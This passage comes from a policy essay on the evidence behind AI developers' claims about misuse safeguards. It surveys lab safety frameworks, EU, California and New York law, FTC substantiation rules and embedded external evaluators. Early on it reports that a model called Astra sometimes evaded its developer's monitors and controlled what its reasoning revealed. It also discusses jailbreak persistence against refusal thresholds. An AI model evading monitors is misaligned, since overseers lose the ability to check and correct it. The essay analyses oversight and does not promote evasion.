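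OpenAI's heading for its second claim describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", which goes further than the evidence. The tests show that the model gave safer answers to a set of difficult requests. Some of those requests came from real users, which makes the tests more realistic than ones experts wrote from scratch. But those users were writing to an older model and could not react to Astra's answers.

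In the same overview, OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because it is better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals and sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. This finding concerns the model's own behaviour more than misuse, but publishing an unfavourable comparison on launch day gives readers some reason to trust the favourable ones.

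Anthropic's claim about cooperation with misuse is unusual because it relies on tests of a different model from the one on sale. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the two share an underlying model. The inference is reasonable for the model's willingness to help, but it does not cover the classifiers that distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes safeguards that "prevent it from performing certain tasks" in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The phrase "certain tasks" is suitably narrow because it refers to the model's behavior, not the amount of misuse. But "prevent" is too strong, since Anthropic says it aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly, not impossible. The FDA let Purdue write only that OxyContin's design was expected to make injection "difficult", and that word would suit Fable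 5.1 better.

### How the labs decide that safeguards are sufficient

Each large developer has a safety framework, a document that sets out which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company must do before releasing a model that has them. The frameworks differ in how they define sufficient precautions.

Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it would not meaningfully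 add to the overall risk. This provision accounts for displacement, but it also means that one careless company could lower the standard for others.

OpenAI has used the framework cautiously at least once. After testing a model more advanced than Sol, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities and announced this the next day. OpenAI was right to treat uncertainty about a capability as a reason for concern. It had also paused a large training run until new safety and security requirements were in place, and restarted it on August 28.

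Anthropic's 2025 policy required red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help. The chief executive and a designated officer made the final decision. Since February 2026 the company has relied more on its periodic risk reports, in which it argues from the combined evidence.

Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case for a model that reaches one of its critical capability levels, and the company's own governance bodies judge whether the case is adequate. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a high-risk model had to stay inside the company until mitigations reduced its risk to "moderate", as judged by senior research and product leaders.

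xAI's framework of August 2025 had the simplest test. The company would release a system if it answered fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted requests. Outsiders could check such a rule if they had the requests, which is more than they can do with words such as "sufficiently". But it measures only the property. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who rephrased a request ten times would get an answer about 40% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a persistent person who learns from each refusal would probably do better.

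None of these tests requires a company to show that misuse fell after it deployed an earlier safeguard. The company that wants to sell the model also decides whether the evidence is good enough. Boards and outside reviewers can object, but the company does not need a regulator to approve the wording of its safeguard claims, whereas a drug maker needs the FDA to approve the wording on its label.

### What the law requires

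Three laws directly address safeguards for the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and their developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to comply. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power and places the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

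| | EU code, safety and security chapter | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Legal duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Evidence before release | Tests of safeguards, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | A published framework and a summary of risk assessments | Largely as in California |
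| After release | Continuous monitoring, with access for outside evaluators | Reports of critical safety incidents | Reports of safety incidents |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Proof that misuse fell | No | No | No |

The EU code requires the most of developers. Those that sign it must make their safeguards robust to attacks, including jailbreaks, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. In the report, they must justify their decision that the risk is acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer whose justification assumes that no universal jailbreak is in circulation should state that it would reconsider the decision if one were.

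The code also requires monitoring after release. Suggested methods include privacy-preserving analysis of usage logs, searches of public forums and known malware, and records of users who broke the rules. Developers must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards if one exists. An uplift trial of a safeguard would need that version as its comparator. A developer could therefore use the code's methods to find out whether misuse fell, but could also comply without making that comparison.

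Signing is optional, but a developer that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that it does. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission can fine a company that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

SB 53 requires less evidence but has stricter rules about what developers say. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, judges whether its mitigations are adequate and uses outsiders to check them. Before releasing a new model, it must summarise the results. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

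The law also forbids a company from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Statements are exempt if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

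The exception could matter a great deal for honest mistakes. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 list of users exempt from its classifiers left out the contractor platforms. If nobody preparing the list knew about that gap, Anthropic wrote it in good faith. Whether the omission was also reasonable would depend on what the company had done to check that its safeguards were running. Such a rule encourages developers to verify a claim before publishing it, though it does not prescribe a method.

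SB 53 leaves out most everyday misuse. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property. A false claim that a classifier had halved romance scams and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people died, would both fall outside the rule. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a single death to which a model contributed, so a similar case in Europe might have to be reported within ten days.

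New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators then agreed on amendments that replaced the prohibition with duties closer to California's. Under the original provision, a developer defending a release in court would have needed evidence that its safeguards had reduced the risk to a reasonable level, though not proof that misuse fell. The amended act mainly requires developers to disclose what they did.

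### Evidence before the advertisement

An older American rule covers the everyday claims that SB 53 leaves out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising, and under its 1984 policy statement a company must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement mentions a particular level of proof, such as a clinical test, the company must have at least that level of proof.

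When an advertisement mentions no proof, the FTC considers factors such as the kind of claim and product, the benefits if the claim is true, the consequences if it is false, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. A claim about a new flavour of toothpaste therefore needs less support than a claim that a medicine works.

The FTC applied this rule to an AI product in 2025. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-generated text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, Workado had built the tool for academic writing, and its accuracy on general text was only 53%, barely better than a coin toss. The company settled, and the final order forbids it to make claims about the accuracy of such tools without competent and reliable evidence.

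AI developers could easily repeat Workado's mistake of testing a product on one kind of material and advertising it for all kinds. AISI's red team found that safeguards can be far stronger on biology than in other areas, so a developer that tested only biology and advertised a model that "resists jailbreaks" would be using results from its best-protected area to support a claim about all the others.

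Under the same rule, a claim that a classifier blocks 99% of attempts with a known technique would require testing the classifier against that technique. The claim "Our safeguards reduce misuse" would require more evidence because it is about what people do. Experts could reasonably expect some comparison of misuse with and without the safeguard, especially for common crimes such as fraud, where a company could make that comparison at modest cost. For biological weapons, a false claim could do great harm, which is a reason to require strong evidence. But a developer can offer only tests, so it should describe them without claiming that its safeguards reduce misuse.

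The FTC's rule fits some safeguards poorly. A claim is deceptive only if it is likely to affect what customers do, and most customers don't choose a chatbot because it refuses to help terrorists. But a parent may well choose one because its maker promises safer behaviour for teenagers, and a school or bank may ask about misuse before signing a contract. The FTC would have a stronger case over claims made to those buyers than over a system card, which may not count as advertising. The rule also protects customers, but the victims of misuse are usually other people.

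### Outsiders with access to the labs

Someone who can see the evidence behind a claim may not need the developer to publish that evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed the company's risk reports, would get employee-like access. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators received company equipment and workspace.

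METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in a few categories that the two agreed on in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers that Anthropic redacted something and say whether the redaction seems justified.

Redactions can still remove most of the evidence a reader needs. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's research, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, which covers much more than the categories it announced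 in October.

The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment on the hardest points. METR has given some reason for that trust by disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

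OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups study whether models behave as their developers intend, how well monitoring works and what happens inside the models.

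Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not employee-like. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

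Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

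The rule about conversations protects OpenAI from rumours, but also gives it some control over inconvenient facts that only its employees know. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

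*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers routinely give companies this time. It should have a deadline, because the FDA's experience with OxyContin shows how long a finding can be delayed without one.

A bigger limitation for claims about misuse is that the assessments largely address other risks. OpenAI's first phase covers models during training and internal use, not what customers do with them. METR's published work at Anthropic in November was about automated research. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, but has given them less access than METR.

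Embedded assessors would nevertheless be well placed to check an outcome claim. One of the four claims Apollo will examine is about an outcome, that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". Another is about a property, that the company could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Examining both makes sense because a record without incidents means little if the monitoring would have missed them. An assessor could treat misuse the same way, first measuring what share of harmful conversations a developer detects and then checking whether the number of harmful conversations fell after a new safeguard. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. The eleven months when Anthropic's classifiers were off for contractors are an example.

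### How much proof to demand

The argument for stricter proof is that developers cite their safeguards to justify releasing models they consider dangerous without them. If the safeguards work less well than the developer believes, much of the harm falls on people outside the company who had no say in the decision.

Stricter rules would also help developers that do careful work. A company that spends months measuring misuse and finds a 15% reduction now sounds less impressive than a rival that writes "significantly safer" after a week of testing. If both needed the same evidence to make the same claim, the careful company would benefit from its work.

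Small companies can fairly object to the cost of a trial. Testing a warning requires thousands of accounts that have made suspicious requests, and a start-up may not have them. The objection is much weaker for a developer with a billion users. California already exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties, and a rule on evidence could use a similar threshold. Smaller companies could limit themselves to claims about the mitigation's properties, which they can test cheaply.

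Delay is a more serious problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that, so a study that took a year would describe a product that nobody was using. Worse, requiring developers to prove that a safeguard works before introducing it would leave people unprotected while the study ran. Developers should be able to introduce a safeguard without proof, but should need proof before claiming that it works. A company could introduce a classifier today, describe it as a filter that blocks certain requests, and wait for a month of data before announcing that the classifier had reduced fraud.

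Anyone who measures misuse has to look at what people write, and most of those people have done nothing wrong. Keeping conversations for longer would make before-and-after comparisons easier, but it would also leave more data for thieves to steal or governments to demand. Much of the work needs only a random sample and totals by topic, and an assessor can check the grading on the lab's premises without removing any conversations. But reviewers would still have to read some private messages to find out how often the grading model is wrong. A law that required outcome evidence should limit who may read these messages and how long they may keep the sample.

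Developers also worry that publishing their evidence would help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold working jailbreaks and the questions that came closest to getting an answer, but not the number of testers, the hours they spent, the share of attempts that succeeded, or the rate of misuse before and after a change. These figures might direct an attacker to the weakest product, as public rankings of models already can, but they would also put pressure on its developer to improve it. Where even these figures would reveal too much, the developer could show them to an assessor, who could publish whether they support the claim.

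Some harms are too rare for a reduction to be measured, and no rule can overcome that. If the law required a measured reduction in biological attacks, an honest developer could never claim that a mitigation reduces misuse, and a less honest one might present a drop in flagged conversations as proof. For these harms, regulators can instead require good tests, a published argument and access for outsiders.

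Strict rules on claims could also lead developers to publish less, because a company that fears a fine for a misleading statement is safest saying nothing. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by requiring large developers to publish their assessments as well as forbidding them to mislead. A rule on misuse would need both requirements. For common crimes such as fraud, it could require large developers to report a misuse rate each quarter, measured the same way each time, whether or not the rate had improved.
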